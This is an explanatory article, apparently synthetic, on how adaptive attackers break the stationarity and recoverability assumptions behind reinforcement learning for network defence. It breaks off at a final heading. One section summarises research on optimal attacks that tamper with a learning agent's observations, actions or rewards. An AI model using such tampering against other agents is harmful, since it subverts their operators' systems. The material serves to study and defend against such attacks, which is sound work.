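# Reinforcement learning against attackers who adapt: non-stationary environments and the loss of ergodicity

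## What does standard reinforcement learning assume about its environment?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers have used it to play games, control robots and, in simulation, defend computer networks, where the program decides from hour to hour whether to keep watching a machine or take it offline for repair. Most of the theory assumes that the rules governing the program's environment stay fixed while it learns, and that the program can recover from any mistake. An attacker who changes tactics in response to the defender can violate both assumptions.

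### A defender on a small network

An example network has one workstation and one file server. At any hour it is in one of three states: clean, foothold (an attacker controls the workstation) or breached (the attacker has the server too). The defender has two actions, watch and restore. An hour of watching earns a reward of 1 on a clean network, 0.6 with a foothold and 0 after a breach. Restoring takes everything offline for an hour, earns nothing and leaves the network clean. While the defender watches, an attacker gains a foothold on a clean network with probability 0.1 per hour, and an attacker with a foothold breaches the server with probability 0.2 per hour.

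Standard reinforcement learning assumes that its environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines a policy's value as the expected sum of rewards from following it from a given state. An MDP also assumes that the defender can see the state. Real defenders see only alerts and log entries and have to guess where the attacker is, so guarantees for MDPs overstate how well they can do.

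If a process never ends, its total reward may be infinite. One remedy is to use the average reward per step. On the example network, a defender who restores at the first foothold gets ten clean hours on average and then loses one to repairs, for an average reward of 10/11, or about 0.91, per hour. Waiting for a breach before restoring yields 13/16, or about 0.81. The more popular remedy is to multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, point out that this amounts to assuming a constant chance of 1 − γ per step that the process ends. The choice matters for security because, with γ = 0.99, a reward 500 hours away counts for less than one per cent of a reward now, so a discounting defender gives little weight to whether the network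 still works in three weeks.

The attacker is hidden inside the transition probabilities. Suppose that on a clean network the attacker tosses a coin each hour and either rests or sends a phishing email, which works one time in five. Half of one fifth is the 0.1 above. A Markov game makes the attacker explicit: it is an MDP with two or more players, whose joint actions determine the next state and the rewards. If the attacker picks action b in state s with probability ν(b | s), the defender faces an ordinary MDP with transition probabilities

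P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b).

The reduction holds for exactly as long as ν stays the same.

Regret measures what it costs to learn on the job. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as Tρ\* minus the reward collected in T steps, where ρ\* is the best long-run average that any policy achieves. A defender who collects 800 points in the first 1,000 hours on the example network has a regret of about 109. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average reward catches up with the optimum. (Against an opponent who reacts, "the best policy" becomes ambiguous, and theorists have split regret into several kinds.)

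### Where the fixed rules enter

An environment is stationary if its transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time. The network may move between clean and breached every day, but the probability of each move stays the same.

Q-learning, one of the oldest and most widely taught algorithms in the field, shows how much depends on this. It keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the discounted reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, it updates that number:

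Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) ].

The bracket is a fresh sample of what the action is worth, and the step size α sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that the estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and, for every state and action, the step sizes sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. The first step-size condition lets the estimates recover from a bad initial guess, and the second makes the steps shrink fast enough for the noise to die out. A step size of 1/n at the nth visit meets both conditions and makes the estimate a plain average of all samples so far, in which the oldest counts as much as the newest.

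Weighting all samples equally in an average is sensible if they come from one source. If the attacker changes tactics after 1,000 samples, another 1,000 under the new tactics move the average only about halfway to the correct new value.

Q-learning's convergence proof also assumes a single, fixed transition law. Watkins and Dayan imagine each experience written on a card, with the cards stacked in order. To simulate an action in some state, one searches down from the top for a card showing that state and action, then tosses a coin weighted by the card's step size to decide whether to replay the card or keep looking. Q-learning's estimates are exactly the optimal values of this card game. As the deck grows, the game's probabilities approach those of the real process, because every card is an unbiased sample of the same transition law. If the cards come from two different attackers, the deck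 describes a mixture of both, and there is no single process whose optimal values the estimates can converge to.

One can instead keep α constant, although the convergence theorem then no longer applies. *Learning to Act*, a chapter of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, notes that the estimate then keeps fluctuating as long as the samples vary, but can track a changing target. At α = 0.1, a sample loses half its weight after about seven more samples.

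The theorem also requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, which Watkins and Dayan call the most important condition. These experiences need not form a continuous history, so a simulator can place the defender in a breached network as many times as necessary. On a live network, the defender can reach a state only by moving there from the state it is in. Lecture notes also titled *Q-Learning* accordingly require an exploration policy whose long-run distribution gives every state-action pair a positive probability. Convergence then depends on which states the defender can return to from which others.

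### Which states lead back to which

"All states are eventually reachable" loosely summarizes several conditions. Some concern a single policy. Fixing a policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The other conditions concern the MDP as a whole, and they differ mainly in whether they restrict every policy or only require that a suitable one exist.

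| Condition | Requirement | On the example network |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible chain | Under the given policy, every state leads to every other | Holds if the defender restores only after a breach |
| Unichain chain | Under the given policy, the process ends up in one closed set of recurring states | Holds even if the defender only watches; the set is then "breached" alone |
| Ergodic MDP | Every fixed policy settles into one recurring set of states | Fails |
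| Communicating MDP | For any two states, some policy leads from one to the other | Holds |
| Weakly communicating MDP | As for communicating, except for states that every policy leaves for good | Holds |

The ergodic condition must hold under every policy, including those no competent defender would use. The example network fails it because of one such policy, which always restores the network when it is clean and only watches when it is breached. Under this policy, a clean network stays clean and a breached one stays breached, so the long-run average reward depends on the starting state.

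Papers define "ergodic" differently. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) requires the recurring set of an ergodic MDP to contain every state, and reserves "unichain" for MDPs in which some states may lie outside that set. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) also requires every policy's chain to be aperiodic, meaning that its returns to a state are not limited to multiples of some fixed interval longer than one step.

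A condition that must hold for every policy is hard to meet in any network of realistic size. *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012) gives a simple example in which two separate unichain systems are joined by one link in each direction. The combined system is weakly communicating, but in general it is no longer unichain, because a policy that never uses the links keeps the process in the half where it started. Two connected office networks have this structure. Much recent theory therefore assumes only the weaker condition, that the system is weakly communicating. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the best achievable average reward is then still the same from every starting state.

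A network can be unichain even if a defender can never recover it from a breach. Suppose every policy eventually leads to a breach that no action can repair. Every policy then has a single recurrent set, the breached state, so the network is unichain. The long-run average reward is zero from every starting state, so it does not depend on the start. The communicating condition rules this case out because it requires a way back from the breach, which is why it is the usual formal version of "every state can be reached again".

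### Recoverability as a number

A way back may exist and still be very long. Jaksch and colleagues measure this with the diameter D of an MDP, the longest expected time needed to travel between two states under the best policy for that trip:

D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over π of E[ steps from s to s′ under π ].

An MDP has a finite diameter exactly when it is communicating. In the example network, the diameter D is 15 hours, for the trip from clean to breached (ten hours to a foothold and five more to a breach). The definition includes trips that no defender wants to make. If restoring a breached network works only one time in a hundred, getting back to clean takes 100 hours on average and getting from there to a foothold takes another ten, so D rises to 110 hours, for the trip from breached to foothold.

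Their algorithm, UCRL2, counts how often each action in each state has led where. From these counts it builds the set of all MDPs that remain statistically plausible, picks the one with the highest achievable average reward, and follows a near-optimal policy for it until the visits to some pair of state and action have doubled. Then it recomputes. The optimism drives exploration: either the favourable model is right, or the data soon correct it. UCRL2 pools counts from the entire past, so it relies on stationarity as heavily as Q-learning does. For S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, its regret after T steps is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

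34 · D · S · √( A · T · log(T/δ) ).

Without the constants and the logarithm, this is D S √(AT). D appears because an exploratory action can take the learner to a bad part of the MDP, and it may need up to D steps to return.

The bound is too loose to be a useful forecast for the small network. At 95 per cent confidence and D = 15, it drops below the trivial limit of one lost point per hour only after about 100 million hours, or 11,000 years. It is useful for showing how regret scales with D. Raising D from 15 to 110 multiplies the guaranteed ceiling by more than seven. If restoring never works after a breach, the breached state is a trap, so D is infinite and the bound no longer guarantees anything. Jaksch and colleagues also show that no algorithm can remove the dependence on D entirely. For any learning algorithm, and for large enough S, A, D and T, there is an MDP on which its expected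 regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT).

### The other meaning of ergodicity

So far "ergodic" has described which states a process keeps returning to, but it also describes averages. A reward process is ergodic in this second sense if the average reward over one endless run equals the average across many parallel runs at a single moment. Standard reinforcement learning maximises an expected value, which is an average over many runs, but the owner of a network has only one run.

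*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but carries a 1 per cent risk that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, against 80 for the safe one, but a robot that always takes it has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500 trips.

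Baumann and colleagues also prove that reachability implies equal averages under certain conditions. They assume finitely many states and actions, fixed transition probabilities, and rewards that depend only on the action and the transition. If the policy's chain is irreducible and aperiodic and starts from its own long-run distribution, the two averages agree at every step. If the chain is only unichain and aperiodic, they agree in the limit, wherever it starts. This is because the distribution over states converges to one long-run distribution, so the average across runs tends to the expected reward under it. The average over a single run tends to the same value because the run visits the states in the same proportions. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since constant rewards give equal averages on any chain.

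The limit version is weaker than it sounds. Like the requirement of a single recurring set, it can hold even when ruin is certain. On the direct route, the average over many robots is still positive at the tenth trip, while any one robot's average over endless trips is zero, so the strict equality fails. But "destroyed" is the only recurring state, so the chain is unichain, and both averages are zero in the limit.

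The averages can also differ without any trap. In the tutorial's other example, a gambler bets all their wealth on a fair coin every round, and each toss raises that wealth by 50 per cent or cuts it by 40 per cent. Expected wealth grows by 5 per cent per round, but the typical gambler's wealth shrinks by about 5 per cent, because each reward depends on the wealth left from earlier rounds. Baumann and colleagues report that agents trained with the standard algorithm PPO also lost money at this game.

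### Resets supply the way back

Most experiments never test whether an agent can return to earlier states, because the simulator restores the starting position at the end of each episode. *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that every policy in such a process has a unique stationary distribution, and that slightly perturbing the process makes the Markov chain under every policy ergodic. These results hold even if the environment's own dynamics offer no way back, because the restart provides one.

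*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) treats resets as part of the environment's transitions. With probability ε the next state is drawn from the initial distribution, and otherwise it follows the environment's own dynamics. Typical benchmarks reset every 100 to 1,000 steps. When the researchers lengthened the interval from 1,000 to 200,000 steps for a standard algorithm, performance fell sharply on two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a fish that has to swim to a target. A small change to the learning rule restored the cheetah's performance. It did not help the fish, which has to swim away from the target after reaching it before it can practise again. On a task in which a robot arm inserts a peg, frequent resets gave a perfect final score, while four methods with resets at least 100,000 steps apart scored between 0 and 0.02. On a table-tidying task,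 however, three methods designed for rare resets beat the one with frequent resets.

Resets also change what a defender learns. Suppose that restoring a breached network never works, but the simulator resets everything to clean once every 100 hours on average. The diameter of the simulated MDP is then about 110, roughly the same as if repairs worked one time in a hundred, and UCRL2's guarantee applies. After a breach in training, the defender loses only the reward from the rest of the episode, whereas on a live network, which has no resets, it loses all later reward.

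## How does an adapting attacker make the environment non-stationary?

A Markov game separates the attacker's choices from how the network responds to them. In the phishing example, the attacker decides how often to send an email, while the network's filters and staff determine that one email in five works. A change of tactics alters how often the emails arrive but not their success rate. A defender who sees only states and rewards cannot tell a change in the attacker's tactics from a change in the network, so to the defender, the environment seems to have changed.

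### How a change of tactics reaches the defender

The earlier formula for the defender's transition probabilities assumed a fixed attacker policy ν. If the attacker can change tactics, a policy μ_t that depends on the time t takes its place, and the defender experiences

P_t(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ_t(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b).

On the right-hand side only μ_t carries a time index. The game's rules, P(s′ | s, a, b), never change, but P_t moves whenever μ_t moves, unless the attacker merely swaps one action for another with the same effects. Rewards behave the same way:

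r_t(s, a) = Σ_b μ_t(b | s) · r(s, a, b).

Suppose the attacker on the small network stops tossing a coin and sends an email every hour. The hourly risk of a foothold on a clean network doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. A defender who restores at the first foothold now averages a reward of 5/6, or about 0.83, per hour instead of 0.91. Restoring at the first foothold is still the best policy, but every value the defender has learned is now wrong.

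The formula also limits how much P_t can change. P_t is a weighted average of the game's own probabilities, so if the attacker shifts a tenth of its probability from one action to another, no next state becomes more or less likely by more than ten percentage points. An attacker who can only rest or send emails cannot raise the foothold risk above 0.2.

Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that the learner's optimal policy becomes a best response, which depends on what the other players are doing. If the others do not learn, they add, the environment is Markovian and ordinary single-agent algorithms suffice. The other agent does not have to be hostile to make the environment non-stationary. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) starts from the same problem for two agents who share a reward, where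 the second agent's presence makes rewards and transitions non-stationary for the first.

### Four kinds of attacker

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe an opponent by a rule that maps the history of observations to a policy. An opponent that does not adapt has the same policy for every history. One that adapts slowly changes its policy by at most a small amount per step, while one that adapts abruptly can change it by any amount. For a defender, it also matters whether the attacker reacts to the defender's behaviour and whether the attacker can gain new actions.

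| Attacker | What determines μ_t | What the defender faces |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One policy for all time | An ordinary MDP |
| Oblivious | A schedule or chance, regardless of the defender | Probabilities that change on their own |
| Adaptive | The defender's past or present behaviour | Probabilities that change because of what the defender does |
| Gaining new actions | A growing list of options | Probabilities outside the range of all earlier tactics |

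A fixed attacker can still act at random, as the coin-tossing phisher does. An oblivious attacker, whose choices do not depend on the learner's earlier ones, can also be hostile. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) studies an oblivious adversary who picks both the transition probabilities and the losses.

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Strategic Learning for Active, Adaptive, and Autonomous Cyber Defense*, list adaptivity as a characteristic of modern attacks, meaning that attackers learn the defence strategy and the unpatched vulnerabilities during the interaction and tailor their own strategy to them. They also argue that a defence is not secure enough if it relies on perfect protection against vulnerabilities, because systems always contain undiscovered or unpatched ones, or on perfect knowledge of attacks, because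 deception and noise keep the defender from modelling the attacker perfectly.

A new attacker action can change which of the defender's policies is better. Suppose the attacker on the small network obtains a stolen password that gives a foothold four times in five. Restoring at the first foothold now earns about 0.56 per hour, because the attacker is usually back within an hour or two. Waiting for a breach before restoring, previously the worse policy, earns about 0.59. The order reverses only when the hourly foothold risk exceeds two thirds, and no mixture of resting and phishing could raise it that high. Some algorithms prepare for a known set of opponent strategies and identify which one is in use. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues warn that if the opponent adds a strategy to the set, such an algorithm will play suboptimally after most of the opponent's changes.

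### Two servers and one learner

A smaller game shows how much the kind of attacker matters. Each day a defender guards server A or server B, and loses 1 if the attacker hits the other one. For years the attacker has hit A 80 per cent of the time, so the expected value of guarding A is −0.2 and that of guarding B is −0.8. The defender has learned both values and treats each day as a separate problem. It always guards the server with the higher value, and updates only the value of the server it guarded.

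One day the attacker switches wholly to B. With a step size of 0.1, the value of guarding A after n losing days is

−1 + 0.8 · 0.9ⁿ.

This falls below −0.8 after 14 days, and the defender moves to B. A defender who averages all samples, and already has 1,000 for guarding A, instead holds the value −(200 + n)/(1,000 + n). It needs more than 3,000 losing days, or over eight years, before it switches to B. In the survey's terms, Q-learning is one of the algorithms that "ignore" changes in the opponent, while others "forget" old information in favour of recent observations, and a constant step size is about the simplest way to do that.

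Some of the delay arises because the defender updates only the value of the server it guarded. With only two servers, the day's result reveals where the attacker struck, so the defender could also work out what guarding the other server would have earned. If it updated both values every day, it would switch after 5 days with the constant step size and after 601 days with averages over the same 1,000 days. A defender on a real network often cannot do this, because it does not learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

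Now suppose the attacker keeps switching. An oblivious attacker who changes servers every 100 days costs the learner with the constant step size about 17 losing days per switch, or 0.17 per day. An adaptive attacker does far more damage by changing servers the day after the defender does:

- The defender loses for 14 days, moves to B and blocks one attack.
- The attacker moves to A, and the defender loses for five days before it follows.
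- The defender blocks one attack at A, the attacker moves back to B, and five more losses follow.

This cycle of one success and five losses repeats forever, so the defender's average loss is 0.83 per day. Because the learning rule contains no randomness, an attacker can easily predict the defender's moves and win on the sixth day too. Tossing a fair coin every day would have limited the average loss to 0.5.

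The damage comes from the timing of the attacks, which depends on the defender's moves. Counting the attacks would not reveal this, because over many six-day cycles the attacker hits each server half the time, as an attacker choosing at random would.

### Change that the defender causes

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2022) calls change passive if only external factors cause it, active if it results from the learner's past interactions with the system, and hybrid if both occur. Its example of active change is a robot that does a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers later rewards for both gaits by a small percentage. Running still gives the higher reward on any given day, so a method that attributes the decline to outside causes will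 have the robot run every day and wear out the motors further. If each run cuts later rewards by one per cent, then after 23 runs the reward for running is lower than the reward for walking was on the first day.

The two-server defender makes a similar mistake. Moving to the server under attack is sensible given the past two weeks, but the move sends the attacker elsewhere. The defender needs to know where the attacker will go if the defender moves, so a better forecast of where the attacker will go if the defender stays put would not help.

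This also changes what the defender can learn from its records. A log of how the environment changed last year is useful under any future policy if the change is passive, but if the change is active, the log shows how the environment changed under last year's policy. Chandak and colleagues point out that if the robot mostly ran while collecting data, the data will show walking getting worse too. Extrapolating that decline would predict how well the robot will walk if it keeps running. Likewise, a log of attacks on an old defence is weak evidence of how attackers would respond to a new one.

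Their method, OPEN, corrects for this by giving more weight to past episodes whose recorded actions are more likely under the new policy than under the old one. It uses these weights to estimate both how well the new policy would have performed in each past episode and how the environment would then have changed. The researchers tested OPEN on the robot, a car whose engine wears out, a diabetes simulator and the dispatch of air ambulances. A method that ignored change made larger errors the faster the environment changed. A method built for passive change did better, and OPEN usually did better still, although its estimates sometimes varied widely when the environment changed fast.

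None of these four environments contains an opponent with its own goals. In the paper's longer version, the researchers describe opponents who respond to the learner as "related to" active change. The difference matters because an attacker picks the response that does the most harm, while a robot's motors wear in the same way whatever the robot is planning.

A security model can exclude non-stationarity by assuming that the attacker does not adapt. Huang and Zhu do this in their work on honeypots, which are decoy machines that lure attackers so that the defender can study them. Their defender uses Q-learning to decide whether to eject an intruder, quietly record its activity, or interact with it at a low or high level. The attacker's characteristics determine where it goes next, how long it stays and how much the defender learns. The step sizes shrink as Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires,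 which makes sense only if those characteristics stay the same. Huang and Zhu justify treating them as fixed by assuming that the attacker does not recognise the honeypot and so has no reason to disrupt the learning. However, a defender who experiments carelessly could cause the attacker to start adapting because, as Huang and Zhu note, changing the response during an attacker's stay may reveal the honeypot.

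### A fixed defence gives the attacker a stationary problem

The averaging formula works in both directions. If the defender follows a fixed policy π, the attacker faces

P(s′ | s, b) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b),

which is an ordinary MDP. The convergence theorems that fail for a defender against a changing attacker hold for an attacker against an unchanging defender.

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) prove a broader version of this in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker sits between a victim and its environment, and can tamper with the state, the victim's observations, its actions or its rewards, within limits that keep the attack stealthy. They divide each time step into four stages, one for each kind of tampering, and define a "meta-MDP" whose states record what has happened so far within the step. The victim's policy becomes part of the transition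 probabilities. If the attacker shows the victim a false observation o†, the victim takes action a with probability π(a | o†). An optimal policy for this meta-MDP is an optimal attack.

An attacker can compute such an attack in time polynomial in the size of the problem, provided that rewards take finitely many values or the attacker does not change them. An attacker who knows neither the environment nor the victim's policy can learn the attack with standard reinforcement learning, as long as it can observe the interaction between them. This is a strong assumption, because an intruder on a real network seldom sees everything the defender sees.

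McMahan and colleagues illustrate the result on a 10 × 10 grid, where the victim must reach a goal without stepping in lava. The victim's optimal route earned a return of 3. The attacker could tamper only in two unmonitored regions. The return fell to 0 when the attacker moved the victim to other cells, to −100 when it showed the victim false positions, and to −160 when it replaced the victim's actions.

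Freezing a trained defender therefore makes the attacker's learning problem easier, but a defender that keeps learning does not necessarily make it hard. McMahan and colleagues extend their construction to victims who use a finite amount of past history, and a learning algorithm is a rule that turns past observations into actions. For example, anyone who knows the greedy two-server defender's step size and starting values can fully predict its behavior. The attacker must then solve a larger meta-MDP, which grows with the size of the victim's policy written as a table of histories.

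The same researchers say that most proposed defences target one known attack. They describe the result as a cat-and-mouse game in which the attacker designs a new attack for each new defence. Each new attack changes μ_t, so the data behind the current defence go out of date.

### Can a larger state restore stationarity?

One might reply that the environment only looks non-stationary because the state leaves something out. In principle this is correct. The extended version of *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) accepts that any source of change can become part of an unobserved state, which makes the enlarged process stationary. If the attacker revises its policy by a fixed rule F, so that

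μ_{t+1} = F(μ_t, s_t, a_t, b_t),

then the pair (s, μ) has fixed transition probabilities even though s alone does not. Including the history has the same effect if the attacker's policy is a fixed function of that history.

The reply works well in the two-server game. The attacker who follows the defender a day late always hits the server the defender left unguarded the day before. If the defender takes yesterday's choice as the state, it faces an MDP with two states and fixed probabilities. The best policy is then to change servers every day, which cuts the daily loss from 0.83 to zero.

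Enlarging the state works because the attacker's rule is simple and fixed. An attacker who notices the alternation can start hitting the server that the defender guarded the day before, and then the defender loses every day. The state must now also include whatever determines when the attacker changes rules. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe algorithms in which each player models the other's model of it. These algorithms need a set of basic strategies to start from, and computing optimal policies with them can take a lot of computation.

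The larger state makes learning harder because it has many more possible values. A record of which server the defender guarded and which the attacker hit has 4 possible values per day, so there are 16,384 possible records of one week and about 268 million of two weeks. Q-learning has to visit each of them many times, and the regret bound for UCRL2 grows in proportion to the number of states. Adding the attacker's policy to the state instead adds continuous quantities. If the attacker has m actions, the policy has m − 1 probabilities for every state of the network. In a model of deception, Huang and Zhu avoid this growth by updating each player's belief about its opponent from the current state instead of the full history. They call this an approximation because it merges histories that may justify different beliefs.

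The defender also never observes μ_t directly and may not even observe the attacker's actions. In Huang and Zhu's model of a defender who keeps changing the system's configuration, neither side sees the other's moves, and each learns only from noisy payoffs. Adding the attacker's policy to the state turns the problem into a partially observable MDP, in which the learner must infer the state from incomplete evidence. Chandak and colleagues warn that past interactions alone may not be enough to identify a hidden variable, even in a stationary environment. McMahan and colleagues note that if the attacker can falsify observations, computing even a nearly optimal policy against one fixed attack is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

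A state that contains the date or the full history can never occur twice. The defender gets at most one sample of each such state, but Q-learning requires infinitely many visits to each state. No policy leads back to an earlier state, so the diameter is infinite and UCRL2's bound guarantees nothing. Chandak and colleagues object to treating a changing environment as one long episode of a larger stationary process because methods for continuing tasks assume that the learner can revisit every state, and it cannot return to past years.

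They split the history into episodes instead and assume that a policy's performance changes from one episode to the next in a fixed way that can be predicted from past performance. This removes the need to identify the hidden state, but it fails if the hidden state changes without affecting performance. Their example is an industrial motor that degrades invisibly until it breaks down. A patient attacker could produce the same record of performance. Huang and Zhu describe attackers who restrain themselves until the right moment to strike, and the defender's rewards may show no sign of the attack before then.

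## How does an attacker break the assumption that every state can be reached again?

An attacker who waits for the right moment may need to strike only once, because a defender cannot undo every kind of damage. A network that can be irreparably damaged fails the communicating condition, which requires that some policy lead from any state to any other. An attacker can also make a recoverable network fail this condition by destroying the means of recovery.

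### Damage that lasts

| Damage | Way back | When there is no way back |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked data | None, since nobody can recall the copies | Always |
| Stolen credentials | Replace the passwords and keys | The attacker has used them to create accounts the defender never finds |
| Lasting foothold | Rebuild the machine from a clean copy | The foothold is in the firmware or in every copy |
| Corrupted training data | Retrain on older records | The corruption began before the oldest surviving record |

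An irreversible change is a trap only if it also keeps the reward low. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow in proportion to time. Suppose a leaked customer list brings a fine worth 50 points, after which the network earns as much per hour as before. The defender's regret rises by 50 and then stops growing, so the leak is not a trap, even though no policy can undo it. If the firm's income depends on a secret design, leaking that design lowers the reward in every later hour and is a trap. The diameter is infinite in both cases, so UCRL2's bound guarantees nothing, although the defender may still do well after the customer list leaks.

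Other damage is merely slow to repair. A firm with 10,000 accounts may need weeks to replace every stolen password, but the attacker loses access once the firm finishes.

### Compromise and repair on one host

Consider a single host that is either clean or compromised. At each step a clean host becomes compromised with probability p = 0.01, and the defender restores a compromised one with probability q = 0.2. In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance, so the share of time c that the host spends compromised satisfies (1 − c) · p = c · q. This gives

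c = p / (p + q) = 0.01 / 0.21 ≈ 4.8 per cent.

A compromised host recovers with probability q = 0.2 at each step, so recovery takes 1/q = 5 steps on average. If the attacker cuts q to 0.002, recovery takes 500 steps on average and the host is compromised about 83 per cent of the time. If the attacker cuts q to 0, a compromised host never recovers, so it can't reach the uncompromised state again.

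The attacker can do this without changing the rules of the game. Suppose a repair succeeds one time in five if the attacker leaves it alone, and never if the attacker sabotages it. If the attacker sabotages 99 repairs in 100, q = 0.002, and if the attacker sabotages all of them, q = 0. Whether the defender's MDP is communicating therefore depends partly on the attacker's policy.

The diameter is a poor warning sign here. It is the longer of the two expected trips, 1/p and 1/q, and starts at 100 steps, the expected trip from clean to compromised. The attacker can lower q from 0.2 to 0.01, which raises the compromised share from 4.8 to 50 per cent, without changing the diameter. The diameter grows only when q falls below 0.01, reaching 500 steps at q = 0.002 and infinity at q = 0.

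A defender also needs a long time to tell a very slow recovery from an impossible one. If each repair attempt succeeds with probability q = 0.002, the chance that 500 in a row fail is still about 37 per cent, and the chance of an unbroken run of failures drops below 5 per cent only after about 1,500 attempts. If the owner plans to retire the host in 200 steps, the distinction hardly matters, because the chance of recovering it in that time is only about one in three.

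### Why trial and error cannot find the traps safely

A defender who does not know where the traps are cannot, in general, learn to avoid them. Kosoy shows this with two environments. In one, action a earns 1 point per step as long as the learner keeps choosing it, while action b leads to a state that earns nothing forever. In the other, the two actions swap roles.

Before its first move, the learner has seen nothing that distinguishes these environments. If it chooses b first with probability x, its expected loss over T steps is at least about xT points in the environment where b is the trap, and about (1 − x)T points in the one where a is the trap. The larger of these losses is at least T/2, so regret grows in proportion to T in at least one environment. More data does not help, because the learner's first informative observation comes only after it has made the choice that may ruin it.

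*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to high reward forever or to disaster, so the learner can neither ignore it nor risk trying it.

An adaptive attacker can choose which of the two environments the defender gets. Suppose a defender finds a suspicious process on a server. The attacker may have designed it to wipe the disks if it is killed, or to wipe them if it is left alone. If the defender always kills such processes, the attacker will choose the first design. A defender who tosses a fair coin instead still has a one-in-two chance of losing the disks, whichever design the attacker chooses.

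Kosoy writes that theorists commonly avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or by dividing time into episodes. In an episodic analysis, either the environment resets after each episode, or regret compares the learner with the best policy from its current position, taking its earlier mistakes as given. By this measure, a learner in a trap has no further regret, since no policy would do better from there. Kosoy notes that algorithms with low regret in this sense, over a sufficiently general class of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

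### Exploring until something breaks

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a related result about agents that never stop exploring. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities, the value of its policy approaches the best value achievable from its current position. This is weaker than sublinear regret, because an agent that has already ruined itself can satisfy it. The environments may be non-stationary and respond to the whole history, so they include attackers who adapt by any computable rule.

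The theorem makes one assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven", that the agent's value does not approach the maximum. Under this assumption, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means roughly that, after some point, the agent never has a recognisable opportunity to cause the event with any fixed positive probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning too limited to destroy itself even if it tried.

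The proof has two steps:

- Suppose the agent has tried some course of action only n times. There is a computable environment that has behaved exactly like the real one so far, but will pay the maximum reward for ever after one more try. An asymptotically optimal agent must do well there too, so it has to try again. It therefore tries every computable course of action infinitely often, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.
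- If one of those courses of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving k separate tries is at most (1 − ε)^k, which tends to zero.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents that are optimal only on average over time. Neither theorem specifies when the disaster will happen, and both depend on requiring optimality in every computable environment. An agent without this requirement can stop exploring. In one of their examples, a safe action always earns 0.5, while another earns nothing until some unknown step, which may never come, and 1 per step from then on. With the prior they choose and a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action on the first step has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for always playing safe. After a failed try at step 100, the probability that the action will ever earn anything is only 1 in 103,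 which is too low to justify further tries. An agent that stops exploring may never find a better policy. For a defender this is often a good trade-off, because some experiments, such as removing the firewall to see whether the network runs faster, are unnecessary.

### The delivery robot over many trips

Risks multiply in the same way for Baumann and colleagues' delivery robot. Its direct route averages about 89 points per trip, against 80 for the safe route, but carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction each time. The probability of surviving 100 direct trips is therefore 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. This is the single-host chain with q = 0, so a host that nobody can repair has the same chance of still being clean after 100 steps.

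The figure of 89 applies only to a robot that is intact when it sets out. Over n trips, the expected total on the direct route is

8,910 · (1 − 0.99^n),

while the safe route earns 80n. The safe route has the higher total from the 23rd trip on, and after 100 trips it has earned 8,000 points against an expected 5,650.

The robot chooses badly because it scores each trip separately or doesn't know the risk, not because it maximises expected value. A planner that knows the risk and maximises expected discounted reward will take the safe route if the discount factor per trip is above about 0.92. Measuring a 1 per cent risk by experience means losing about one robot per 100 trips.

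An attacker can make per-trip scoring much more dangerous. Suppose someone who has learned the robot's route raises the risk to 5 per cent per trip. The direct route still averages 85.5 points per trip and so still scores better, but the robot's chance of surviving 100 trips falls to about 0.6 per cent.

### Staying where return is possible

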